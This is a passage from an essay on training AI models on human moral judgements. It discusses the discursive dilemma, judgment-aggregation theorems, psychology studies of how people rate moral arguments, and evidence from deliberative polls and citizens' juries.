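Training a model on the majority's reasons would produce the answer that the nurse should tell him, while training it on the majority's verdict would produce the opposite answer. The answers conflict even though Ann, Ben and Cara each reasoned correctly from their own premises. List and Pettit call this conflict the discursive dilemma.

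They also describe a more awkward case, in which three employees are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will vote to do so only if they think the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise, so all three vote against the sacrifice, even though each premise has a majority of two to one. A model that reasoned from the majority's premises would recommend a sacrifice that every employee opposed.

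The problem persists in larger groups. If 60 per cent of raters accept each of two premises, and their views of the two are unrelated, only 36 per cent accept both. About 71 per cent would have to accept each premise for a majority to accept the conclusion.

A model can avoid the contradiction as long as it only predicts percentages. In the hospice example, it can consistently predict that two-thirds of people accept each premise and one-third accept the conclusion. But when the model has to advise the nurse, someone must decide whether its advice should follow the popular premises or the popular verdict.

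Averages can also be inconsistent with each other. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives the example of three experts who estimate a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. Each expert's GDP figure is the product of the other two. But the average productivity times the average number of workers is 3,090 billion euros, while the average GDP estimate is about 3,016 billion. The same kind of mismatch could occur when averaging the judgments of people who assess a moral risk by multiplying a harm's likelihood by its severity.

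### The impossibility theorem

Majority voting is not the only method with this problem. List and Pettit prove that no method of combining judgements can meet three conditions and always give the group a rational set of views. The theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge two separate propositions P and Q, the combined proposition "P and Q", and its negation. The conditions are:

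- **Universal domain:** the method works for every possible combination of individual views, as long as each person's own views are rational.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which person holds which set of views.
- **Systematicity:** the group's view on a proposition depends only on what people think of that proposition, and the same rule applies to every proposition.

A rational set of views is complete (it includes every proposition or its negation), consistent (it never includes both) and deductively closed (it includes everything that follows from its contents).

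The proof begins with anonymity and systematicity, which together imply that only the number of supporters matters. In the hospice table, "he could use the truth", "he could bear it" and "it is not the case that both are true" each have two supporters, so the method must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the method rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept that both premises are true, which implies each premise it has just rejected. To extend the proof to larger odd-numbered groups, List and Pettit add pairs of people with opposite views, who cancel each other out. In an even-numbered group, half the members can accept "P and Q" while half reject it, so the method must accept both "P and Q" and its negation, or neither. Mongin (2018) notes that stronger theorems soon superseded this one.

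### Ways round the theorem

A group can escape the theorem by giving up one of its requirements. List and Pettit consider six ways to do so and dismiss two: accepting contradictions and refusing to draw conclusions from accepted premises. An AI developer could use any of the other four.

One option is to hope that people's views converge enough for the majority's views to be consistent. This happens if an odd number of raters can be arranged in a single line so that, for every proposition, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents on the other. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. Discussion might bring raters closer to such an order, which would be a reason to record their views after deliberation, but developers cannot rely on this for every question.

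Another is to give someone the authority to decide, which is roughly what happens when a company writes the rules for its own chatbot. A third is to accept only propositions with very wide support. With k propositions, counting each one and its negation together, the method stays consistent if it requires a majority of more than (k − 1)/k. For the three propositions in the hospice table, the majority must exceed two-thirds, so Ann, Ben and Cara would jointly accept nothing. For ten propositions it must exceed 90 per cent, and a model that followed this rule would accept few propositions about any contested question.

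The last option is to give the premises priority and derive the conclusion from them. This fits the idea of learning from reasons best, but people may disagree about which propositions are the premises. Ann might begin with what the man could do in his last days and work out what the nurse should say. Someone else might be more certain that the nurse is allowed to lie, and infer that the man must have no use for the truth. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) adds that some sets of questions do not divide into premises and conclusions.

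Another argument for starting from the premises is that, if moral questions have true answers, the majority can be more likely to reach them this way. Suppose both hospice premises are true, and each of 101 people has an independent 60 per cent chance of being right about each premise. The majority will be right about both premises roughly 96 per cent of the time. But each person has only a 36 per cent chance of accepting both, so a majority vote on the verdict will almost certainly be wrong.

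Voting on the verdict can do better when the right answer is no, because people can reach that answer through bad reasoning. With three such people and two false premises, the majority's verdict is right about 93 per cent of the time, compared with about 88 per cent for reasoning from the majority's view of each premise. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006) prove in *Democratic answers to complex questions* that voting on premises is always better for reaching the truth for the right reasons, and usually but not always better for reaching the truth on any grounds. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) also favour voting on premises, using a more general model.

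That supports learning from reasons, because a model that is right for the wrong reasons is likely to fail on new cases. But the calculation assumes that people are right about each premise more often than not, and that they are voting on the right premises.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The second assumption is more doubtful. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain the appeal of ordinary preference training by almost the opposite assumption, that people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at defining it, and that their judgements draw on tacit knowledge. An experienced nurse might sense that the man wants comfort more than information, without knowing what in his voice gave her that impression. Her verdict would add that knowledge to the training data, but her stated reason might be "it felt right",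 or something more impressive that had played no part in her judgement.

Psychologists have found that people draw some moral distinctions they can't state. For example, people distinguish between harm as a means and harm as a side effect, but generally don't cite this distinction. Cushman and Greene (2011) describe people whose judgements fit well-known philosophical or legal principles they aren't explicitly aware of, and note that some of these patterns appear by early childhood. In *A dissociation between moral judgments and justifications*, Hauser and colleagues (2007) put moral dilemmas to many people online. Their answers fitted the principle of double effect, which draws the same distinction between means and side effects, and varied little with gender, age, education, ethnicity or religion.

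A model trained on verdicts could learn this distinction, but one trained only on people's stated reasons might never encounter it. A ratio of 64 to 1 does not protect against this problem, because it compares only the two rules the developer thought of. If raters are following a third rule that they cannot state, their reasons could strongly support whichever of the two wrong rules is easier to put into words.

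Moral particularism goes further, holding that an act's moral status depends on the combination of features in its context and never on exceptionless principles (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Particularism*). Jackson (2016), in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, recounts two examples from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it, but not if the book turns out to be stolen. Pain normally counts against an act, but not when a father removes a pin from his daughter's heel and can't avoid hurting her. A model that learned from people's reasons that having borrowed something always favours returning it would have learned something false.

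One reply, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, is that people could not tell right acts from wrong ones unless the two had detectably different properties. So there should be some pattern to learn, although it might be too complicated for anyone to write down. A particularist could take this as an argument for training neural networks on verdicts, since networks can learn patterns that nobody can state. Dancy himself suggested that neural networks might show how people classify cases without principles. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* tests this idea with simple networks that classify moral cases, and raises doubts about it.

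A better reply is that learning from reasons does not require fixed rules. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* gives the example of someone who thinks breaking a promise was wrong, changes their mind on learning that it saved a life, and changes it back on learning that many more people died as a result. The person can say which fact changed their verdict each time. An argument evaluation can record this because the rater judges an argument about one case. A rater could find the planning argument strong for the man in the hospice but weak for a patient who has asked not to be told.

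People can also recognise a good reason they could not have thought of themselves. Someone who has never heard of double effect can still judge an argument that explains it. This answers much of the objection, but only for considerations that somebody has written down, and the nurse's sense of what the man wants may not be one of them.

An intuition that people share across ages and religions could be a prejudice rather than tacit knowledge, and their verdicts would look the same either way. Asking people for their reasons at least gives them a chance to notice that they have none they would defend.

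### Whose reasons count

Training on reasons could also give articulate people more influence than others. If 30 articulate raters write four arguments each and 70 other raters write one each, the articulate 30 per cent supply 63 per cent of the arguments. Developers can correct for this by giving each person the same total weight.

Duplicates are harder to deal with. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies of an answer can distort the scores a reward model learns, because with enough data those scores follow the Borda count. The same would apply to arguments. Suppose 55 of 100 raters prefer the mercy argument to the planning argument, and someone submits a slightly clumsier version of the planning argument, which everyone ranks just below the original. The mercy argument beats each of the other two 55 per cent of the time. The original planning argument beats the mercy argument 45 per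 cent of the time and its own copy every time, an average of 72.5 per cent, so it now comes first although no rater has changed their mind. People who write easily will produce more of these variants, whether or not they mean to influence the result.

A developer might use a language model to merge the duplicates, but the model could easily lose an unusual reason that a less fluent person has struggled to express. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues showing that model-written summaries systematically under-represent minority views and depend on the order of the contributions.

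It would be fairer to ask everyone to rate the same set of arguments, because rating takes much less skill than writing. The developer should also collect each rater's verdict. If Cara thinks every argument for telling the man is strong and every argument against it is weak, but still says the nurse should lie, then something missing from the list is affecting her judgement. It could be a consideration nobody has put into words, or a prejudice. Researchers could change one detail of the case at a time to find out what it is, and then ask Cara whether she thinks it should matter.

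## Psychology experiments on how people judge moral arguments

To rate other people's arguments, Cara has to be able to tell a good argument from one whose conclusion she likes. Psychologists have tested how well people do this, whether arguments change what people think and do, and whether the reasons people give for their judgments are their real reasons. The results are discouraging for a developer who wants to train a model on raw ratings, but they suggest better ways to collect ratings.

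### Telling a good argument from a bad one

In a story psychologists often use, a brother and sister named Julie and Mark sleep together once while travelling abroad in their college holidays. They use contraception, enjoy it, tell nobody and decide not to do it again. Psychologists use the story because most people condemn the siblings at once and arguments rarely change their minds.

In 2012 Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene gave people a story about siblings who had sex using contraception, along with one of two arguments in the siblings' defence. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved to prevent unhealthy children, so it is no guide to right and wrong when the couple use contraception. The weak one was that the siblings had added to the amount of love in the world. Some participants answered immediately, while others had time to think first. The strong argument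 was more persuasive than the weak one only among those who had time to think.

That result has not held up. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) describes two preregistered replications with Czech students, who had either no time or two minutes to reflect. Among the 347 students in the first, neither the strength of the argument nor the time made a difference. Among the 717 in the second, the strong argument did very slightly better, but time to think did not increase its advantage. FORRT's online record of replications, *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, lists two further failures to replicate the original paper. One could not reproduce the paper's other main finding, that people who first solve puzzles requiring reflection become more willing to sacrifice one person to save several.

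The strong argument may not seem strong to most people, and one pair of arguments about incest can't show whether people recognise good moral arguments in general. Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, psychologists at University College London, used many more arguments and asked about their quality directly. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, participants said how strongly they believed eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and then rated an argument about each. The good arguments came from a website that sets out both sides of public controversies. The bad ones had flaws such as circular reasoning or an appeal to popularity.

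*People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that participants rated good arguments higher than bad ones, but that their own beliefs affected the ratings about three times as much as quality did. In one experiment, half the participants rated the arguments before anyone asked what they believed, and the results were the same. In another, the researchers arranged essentially the same sentences into a left-wing and a right-wing argument, each with its own conclusion. Both arguments contained contradictory evidence, but left-leaning participants preferred the left-wing one and right-leaning participants preferred the right-wing one.

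The clearest figures come from a replication in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025), in which 112 Americans rated how well the evidence in each argument supported its conclusion, on a scale from 1 to 6. Half the arguments were good, and half included evidence against their own conclusion. The good ones scored 0.68 points higher on average. Ratings also rose by 0.20 points for each extra point of belief in the conclusion on a seven-point scale, a difference of 1.2 points between people who thought the conclusion extremely false and those who thought it extremely true.

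The size of the gap depends partly on the choice of bad arguments. In an earlier experiment with 152 people, *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) found that arguments resting on a famous person's endorsement scored even lower than self-contradictory ones. If the bad arguments had been worse, quality would have mattered more. The figures also compare people at opposite extremes of belief, and most people's beliefs are closer together.

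Even so, the effect is large enough to mislead a reward model. The 2025 results imply roughly this formula, if we leave out a smaller term for strong beliefs in either direction:

rating = constant + 0.20 × belief + 0.68 × quality

Here belief runs from −3 to +3, and quality is 1 for a good argument and 0 for a contradictory one. A good argument read by people who firmly reject its conclusion scores 0.08 above the constant (0.68 − 0.60), while a contradictory argument read by people who firmly accept its conclusion scores 0.60 above it. A model trained on these ratings alone would learn to prefer the contradictory argument. A model that also received each reader's belief could correct for that belief fairly easily, because the researchers found no evidence that the gap between good and bad arguments depended on whether readers agreed with the conclusion.

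Letting beliefs affect a rating can be rational. Someone with good evidence against a conclusion has some reason to suspect that an argument for it contains a mistake, even if they can't find one. That is a sensible way to decide what to believe, but it doesn't help much in judging how well the stated evidence supports the conclusion, which is what the researchers asked people to do.

### The Moral Competence Test

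Georg Lind, a psychologist at the University of Konstanz, has used a test based on this weakness since the 1970s. *Making Human Traits Visible, Objectively and Validly, through Experimentally Designed Questionnaires* (Lind, 2021) explains that people show moral competence when they judge arguments by their moral quality instead of by whether they agree with them. His Moral Competence Test presents two stories, one about workers who steal evidence and one about a doctor who performs euthanasia. After each story, people say whether the decision was right and then rate six arguments for it and six against, from −4 (strongly reject) to +4 (strongly accept). Each set has one argument from each of the six types of moral reasoning described by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, which range from avoiding punishment to following universal principles.

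The result is a C-score:

C = 100 × variation in ratings due to the type of argument / total variation in ratings

For example, suppose a smaller version has four arguments, and Dora and Eric both think the nurse should tell the man in the hospice the truth.

| Argument | Dora's rating | Eric's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Good argument for telling him | +3 | +3 |
| Poor argument for telling him | +2 | −2 |
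| Good argument for lying | −2 | +2 |
| Poor argument for lying | −3 | −3 |
| C-score | 4 | 96 |

Dora and Eric use the same four numbers as ratings. The numbers average zero, and their squares add up to 26. Dora rates arguments mainly by which side they take. Her ratings average +0.5 for the good arguments and −0.5 for the poor ones, so quality accounts for 4 × 0.5² = 1 of the 26, or about 4 per cent. Eric finds something to respect in a good argument even when it defends lying. His ratings average +2.5 for the good arguments and −2.5 for the poor ones, so quality accounts for 4 × 2.5² = 25 of the 26, or about 96 per cent.

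Most people are closer to Dora. Lind reports that average scores rarely exceed 30. *Assessing moral competence in medical and psychology students* (Zielina, Pinkasová and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 25.7 among 717 Czech students. *Moral judgment competence of midwifery students and its influencing factors* found an average of 11.8 among 213 Chinese midwifery students.

These numbers are hard to interpret because someone who filled in the full test at random would score about 22 on average. Six types of argument account for 5/23 of the variation among 24 ratings by chance alone. A person with a score in the twenties could therefore have been guessing, or could have noticed quality but mostly favored their own side. The midwifery students' average is well below chance, which suggests that their ratings systematically followed something other than the type of argument, most likely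 their own opinion.

A high score doesn't prove good judgement either. The formula rewards consistency, so someone who always preferred the poor arguments would also get 96. The test asks people to accept or reject each argument, and many may take this as asking whether they agree with it. *Moral Competence Test (MCT)*, a guide to the test, summarises a 2015 study by Donald Biggs and Robert Colesante of 772 people in two American samples. After they controlled for which types of argument people preferred, higher C-scores went with more dogmatism and less democratic attitudes. In the test's favour, Lind points to experiments in which people told to fake higher C-scores could not do so, although they could fake a preference for more principled arguments.

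The test's design is its most useful part for training a model. Every type of argument appears on both sides, so a researcher can see whether a rating depends on the argument or its conclusion. A developer could use this design without accepting Kohlberg's ranking or reducing each rater's answers to a single score.

### Whether arguments change minds

People who rate an argument highly don't necessarily change their minds. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018), people chose between two options in moral dilemmas. One group then read reasons for the option they had chosen, another read reasons for the one they had rejected, and a third read both. Everyone rated the reasons and chose again.

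Participants who read only opposing reasons changed their minds more often than those who read only supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small. In all three groups, people were more likely to keep their first choice than to change it. The first choice predicted the final choice far better than the ratings of the reasons did. Participants rated reasons that supported their own choice more favourably, regardless of how they said they had made it.

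These people may have had settled views because they had already weighed the reasons. Stanley, Henne and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization*, with 3,001 Americans and five less heated subjects, including fracking, drone strikes and the gold standard. Participants rated eight reasons on one side or sixteen covering both, and said whether they had considered each reason before. They still favoured reasons for their own position after the researchers accounted for prior knowledge and how new the reasons were. In many cases, those who kept their position became more confident in it after reading many reasons for both sides.

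People can reason well and still keep their view. A real dilemma has a respectable case for each option, and someone who goes from certain to nearly undecided will still give the same answer when forced to choose. The practical difficulty, as with simulated mini-publics, is that a model could predict most final answers by copying the first ones.

Even when people change their minds, an argument may not be the cause. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* proposes asking about the same dilemma a third time to see whether people return to their original answer, since a change that comes from reasons should usually last. In a related study, Rehren (2020) compared judgements about moral dilemmas with answers to two moral questionnaires, and found that reasons could not easily explain how people's views changed over time. Without a comparison group that reads no arguments, researchers would train a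 model to attribute changes to arguments that did not cause them.

### From opinions to conduct

Longer exposure to arguments seems to have more effect. Oktar (2023) found that an introductory course in moral philosophy changed students' views on moral controversies, apparently by making them rely less on intuition. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer looked at what students bought for lunch. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article on the subject, attended a 50-minute discussion, and could also watch a video.

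The researchers then obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52 per cent of larger purchases in both groups contained meat. Afterwards the figure fell to 45 per cent among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52 per cent among the others. Of the students who had studied meat, 43 per cent agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the others.

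This is much better evidence than a questionnaire, because students may tell a teacher what the teacher wants to hear but are less likely to buy a different lunch for that reason. It doesn't show that the argument itself changed what they bought, because the students also heard their classmates' opinions and some watched the video. The researchers later compared classes with and without footage of factory farms and detected no difference in meat purchases, so the footage was probably not essential. Both versions included discussion, however, and experiments on deliberation are better suited to separating its effect from that of the arguments.

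Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman also held a contest for the written argument that would most increase charitable giving. People read an entry and decided how much of a possible $10 bonus to give away. Those who read the winning entry, by Singer and the philosopher Matthew Lindauer, gave more than a comparison group that read an unrelated text. Singer and Lindauer explained that $25 could prevent a case of blindness from trachoma, an eye infection common in poor countries. They asked readers how much they would pay to save their own child's sight, suggested that many would pay a thousand times the $25, and argued that a poor child's suffering must matter more than a thousandth as much as that of the reader's own child.

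This is a real argument, with a premise that a reader could dispute. But it also makes parents imagine their own child going blind, which could lead them to donate even without the arithmetic. The contest judged entries only by the money they raised, so it couldn't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the image. A model trained on the results might use the image and leave out the argument.

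### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

When people who condemn Julie and Mark are asked why, they often mention birth defects or emotional harm. Jonathan Haidt, the psychologist who made the story famous, and his colleagues had an interviewer answer each objection with details from the story, such as that the couple used contraception and that neither of them regretted what happened. Many participants ran out of reasons and still insisted it was wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that moral judgements usually come from intuition and that people find reasons for them afterwards.

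Critics reply that participants may have had good reasons that the interviewer would not accept. A person might doubt that the siblings could have known they would be unharmed, or believe that incest is wrong whether or not it harms anyone. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports that almost no dumbfounded people were left after excluding everyone who endorsed either kind of reason. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) adds that people condemned such acts more strongly when they thought it more likely that the acts could have caused harm. Drawing attention to harms that might have happened, but did not, also made their judgements harsher.

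McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or rationalizations*, object that people may endorse a reason that had no influence on their judgement. When someone ticks "it could have caused harm" on a list, it shows only that they recognise a respectable answer. Their stricter test requires a person to endorse the reason, mention it without prompting, and apply it consistently to other cases. Few participants did all three for harm, and dumbfounding reappeared.

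The experiments with possible harm are good evidence that a reason influenced many of the judgements, so Haidt's interviews can't show that reasons played no part. But consistency across cases is a fair demand, and a developer could adopt it. Someone who says the nurse's lie is wrong because it takes away the man's chance to plan should mind it less if he has only minutes to live. If they mind it just as much, planning was probably not the reason.

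The survey by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg is harder to dismiss. It relied on choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has swapped one's choice for another. The researchers gave 160 people a questionnaire on a clipboard. When a participant turned the first page over, a slip with some of the original statements stuck to the back of the board, exposing statements with the opposite meaning. The participant's ratings stayed in place, so someone who had agreed that a practice was wrong now appeared to have agreed that it was permissible. Most participants overlooked at least one reversed answer, and about half argued clearly for the opposite of their original view on at least one statement.

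Some participants may have had no firm view, and others may have wanted to avoid embarrassment. Either would still be a problem for the developer, because such people also fill in rating forms. The participants' explanations sounded like anyone else's, and a model trained on the transcripts could not have distinguished reasons that came before the answer from reasons that came after it.

Training in philosophy does not seem to solve the problem. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave moral dilemmas to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities, varying the order of the cases. In one pair of cases, a person could save several people from a runaway trolley, in one case by diverting it towards one person and in the other by pushing someone in front of it. The order changed the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's.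 It also changed which general principles they endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect. In a 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that making philosophers wait and encouraging them to consider other versions of the case did not reduce the effects. Philosophers who reported expertise on the issues in question were no less affected.

If the order of two stories can change which principle a philosopher endorses, the principle probably did not produce the verdicts. Experts' explanations may be clearer and better organised than other people's but no more accurate about how they reached their views.

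Asking for a reason can also change the verdict. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 participants, in which people who thought about their reasons paid more attention to moral rules. Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* that they did not become more sensitive to consequences. A rater who would have let the nurse lie might therefore remember a rule about honesty when asked to explain, and change the answer to fit. If a developer compares verdicts collected with and without explanations, some of the difference may come from the request for an explanation.

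### People as critics of other people's arguments

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber explain much of this evidence with their argumentative theory, which holds that reasoning evolved to help people justify themselves and convince others. Someone trying to win an argument has little use for the case against their own view, so people are biased and rather lazy when they produce reasons. They have more to gain from being careful about other people's arguments, since believing a bad one can harm them. In *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, a chapter of their book *The Enigma of Reason*, they ask whether morality is an exception, either because solitary reasoning works better there or because even sound arguments fail to change minds.

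*The selective laziness of reasoning* (2016), by Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues, including Mercier and two of the researchers behind the clipboard survey, supports the contrast. The researchers asked people to solve reasoning problems and explain their answers, then showed them some of their own explanations as if someone else had written them. More than half of those who did not notice rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it if the answer was wrong, so they were not rejecting arguments indiscriminately.

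This supports asking Cara to rate arguments instead of writing them. But the problems in that experiment had correct answers, and moral questions can't be checked that way. People in the experiments on political arguments were also judging other people's arguments, and their beliefs still had a large effect on their judgments. Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts some of this, because people look harder for flaws in arguments for conclusions they reject. But it also predicts that people are better at telling good arguments from bad ones when they oppose the conclusion than when they support it. The 2025 replication found no sign of that, although with 112 participants it could have missed a modest difference.

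Mercier and Sperber expect reasoning to work best in discussion, where people can challenge each other's biases. An online rating form lacks that advantage, because nobody objects when a rater gives a bad argument full marks.

### Collecting better ratings

A developer should ask for the rater's view of the case before showing any arguments. If the developer asks afterwards, they can't tell whether the view affected the rating or the argument affected the view. Asking first doesn't seem to affect ratings, since the order made no difference in the experiment that tested it. The developer should also ask for a verdict before asking for a reason. Some raters should give a second verdict without seeing any arguments, so that the developer can see how many change their answers anyway.

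The arguments need to vary in quality independently of their conclusions. If every good argument about the hospice opposes the lie and every poor one defends it, a model can't learn from the ratings whether raters value good reasoning or dislike lying. Each answer needs both good and poor arguments, all of similar length and equally well written.

Someone still has to decide which arguments are good. For the political experiments, 49 people compared good and bad arguments side by side and confirmed that the good ones seemed better. Most were Democrats, which weakens a check meant to be independent of opinion. For moral arguments, starting with a sound argument and inserting a definite flaw, such as a contradiction or a false statement about the case, would be safer. For example, a version of the planning argument could state that the man has months to live when in the case he has days. Raters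 on both sides should mark it down, and those who do not are probably rating the conclusion. This method would detect careless rating but could not settle whether mercy matters more than planning, because people can disagree about that without either side making a mistake.

Raters should also have time to think, although the evidence for this is weaker than it looked in 2012. In the Czech study, medical students who took longer over the Moral Competence Test scored somewhat higher, but this may be because careful people work more slowly. The developer could easily let raters set their own pace and record how long they take, then check whether they detect more of the planted flaws when they take longer.

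## Evidence from deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

For decades, political scientists have brought ordinary people together, given them information and time to talk, and surveyed them before and afterwards. Unlike online rating forms, these events include discussion, and Leike's plan for simulated citizens would start from recordings of events like them. The events often change people's opinions, but a recording can teach a model how people weigh reasons only if reasons caused the change and somebody said them aloud.

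### How a Deliberative Poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin devised one of the most widely studied formats, the Deliberative Poll. Organisers survey a random sample of the public about policy proposals and invite them to an event, usually lasting a weekend. Everyone who accepts gets a balanced briefing document with the main arguments for and against each proposal. At the event, participants discuss the proposals in small groups. A moderator gives everyone a chance to speak but offers no opinions. Each group also chooses questions to put to a panel of experts with opposing views. At the end, participants answer the original survey again in private.

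Participants in a deliberative poll don't have to agree on anything. Fishkin wants to find out what the public would think if it had looked into the subject properly, so the second survey is an attempt to measure considered judgements. Citizens' juries and citizens' assemblies are mini-publics that combine information and discussion in a similar way, but their members usually write joint recommendations.

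### America in One Room

In 2019, 523 registered voters from 47 American states took part in a Deliberative Poll called America in One Room. They spent a long weekend discussing immigration, healthcare, the economy and taxes, the environment, and foreign policy. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited the participants. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending.

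Before the weekend, participants rated 49 proposals, and Democrats and Republicans were extremely far apart on 26 of them. Afterwards, the parties were closer on 22 of those 26, and the movement was statistically significant on 19 (Stanford News, 2021). *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the changes in policy views as large and also reports a large fall in affective polarisation, or dislike of the other party and its supporters.

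The control group matters because these results concern the proposals with the widest gaps. Some of those gaps were probably a little wider than usual on the day of the first survey and would have narrowed anyway. This narrowing would occur in both groups, so the difference between them is a better measure of the weekend's effect.

A narrower gap between the parties doesn't necessarily mean that people reasoned better, though. If one party was right about a proposal from the start, the best result would be for the other to adopt its view. If both moved to the middle instead, the first party's view would get worse.

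The moderation in participants' views doesn't seem to have lasted. According to PolicyEd (2022), an educational website, they eventually returned to their old views but became more likely to take part in civic life. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, the follow-up by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), found that greater political engagement best explained the lasting differences, according to a summary on PoliSciData, a site about political research.

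Participants' return to their old views could mean that the other people at the event had influenced them more than the arguments had. But participants also went home to a presidential election campaign, and some may have forgotten what they had heard. A developer would have to decide whether a participant's considered judgement was the one they held at the end of the weekend or the one they returned to.

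### What changed people's minds

The control group can show that the weekend changed opinions, but not which part of it did. Participants read the briefing, questioned experts, argued in small groups and spent several days with people from the other party. Larry Diamond, one of the researchers, told Stanford News that people "began to see one another as human beings". Attitudes shifted as participants learned how a proposal would personally affect others.

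This could be good reasoning, social influence or both. Someone who hears an immigrant describe waiting years for a visa learns something relevant about immigration policy, but may also come to like the speaker and want to please them.

Critics of group discussion worry that members may adopt similar views to fit in, that a group leaning one way may become more extreme, and that privileged members may pull everyone else towards their own views. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, James Fishkin and Kyu Hahn looked for these effects in the small groups of 21 Deliberative Polls and reported that none was strong or routine.

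That is reassuring about the format, but it doesn't show that arguments caused the changes. A group's views can converge because everyone heard the same good argument, and two people can give in to pressure in opposite directions without changing the group's average.

Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, cite Sean Westwood's finding that the most effective persuasion in deliberating groups comes from other participants. This is encouraging for training on transcripts, which contain what participants said to each other. But participants can still persuade each other through charm or confidence.

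David Sanders tested five possible explanations for the changes in opinion at EuroPolis, a 2009 Deliberative Poll with citizens from across the European Union, and found limited support for them at best. Other researchers found that the least educated participants, particularly those from Europe's periphery, were the least skilled at deliberating. More skilled participants still listened to them respectfully and seemed just as open-minded. Even so, training a model on the transcripts could favour articulate people.

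Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied a citizens' jury in Far North Queensland. Twelve jurors spent four days considering the future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the World Heritage-listed Daintree rainforest. Much of the change in their views came while they were taking in information, before the formal discussion began. This is the most awkward finding for a developer, because a recording of the discussion would have missed much of the reasoning that mattered.

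The same thing could easily happen with the hospice case. A woman might read the planning argument in a briefing document on Friday night, decide that the nurse should not lie, and then spend Saturday defending her new view. A model trained only on Saturday's transcript would learn that she never changed her mind. A developer could avoid this by surveying participants after they read the briefing, after they hear the experts and after each discussion. The developer could also give some randomly chosen people only the briefing, to separate the effect of reading from the effect of talking.

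### The Deliberative Reason Index

The jurors in Queensland at first favoured upgrading the road, but by the end a strong majority wanted to close it. Niemeyer and Veri explain in a 2022 book chapter that the jurors' opinions on the underlying issues changed relatively little. The jurors had largely agreed from the start that the rainforest and the reefs below it were worth protecting. Campaigners on both sides had drawn attention to misleading claims, and the jurors' choice of policy reflected their concern for the environment only after four days on the jury.

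Verdicts alone would show only that these people changed their minds about a road. Niemeyer and his colleagues wanted to measure the connection between what people believe and what they want done. Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007) had set out the idea behind this in *The Ends of Deliberation*, arguing that good deliberation should produce a meta-consensus, in which people may still disagree about what to do but agree about which considerations are relevant.

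The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) quantifies this idea. Participants first say how much they agree with 20 to 40 statements taken from public debate. In Queensland, one statement was that erosion from the track was permanently damaging the coral reefs, and another was that the track's most important use was for tourism. Participants then rank a short list of policies, which in Queensland ranged from laying bitumen on the track to closing it and restoring the forest.

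Researchers next compare every pair of participants. They calculate one correlation for the pair's answers about the considerations (c) and another for their rankings of the policies (p). They use the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two people put everything in the same order, −1 if their orders are reversed, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The gap between c and p shows whether the pair's agreement about considerations matches their agreement about policies:

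DRI = 1 − 2 × (average of |c − p| over all pairs)

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara rate statements about the man in the hospice. They then rank five things the nurse could do: tell him the truth, ask how much he wants to know, change the subject, fetch a doctor or say yes.

| Pair | Considerations (c) | Preferences (p) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Ann and Cara | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
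| Ben and Cara | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

The average gap is 0.2, so the group's DRI is 1 − 2(0.2) = 0.6. Ben and Cara disagree about what the nurse should do, but they have no gap because they disagree about the considerations to the same degree. Ann and Cara have the largest gap because they agree slightly about the considerations but rank the nurse's options in rather different orders.

### What a score means

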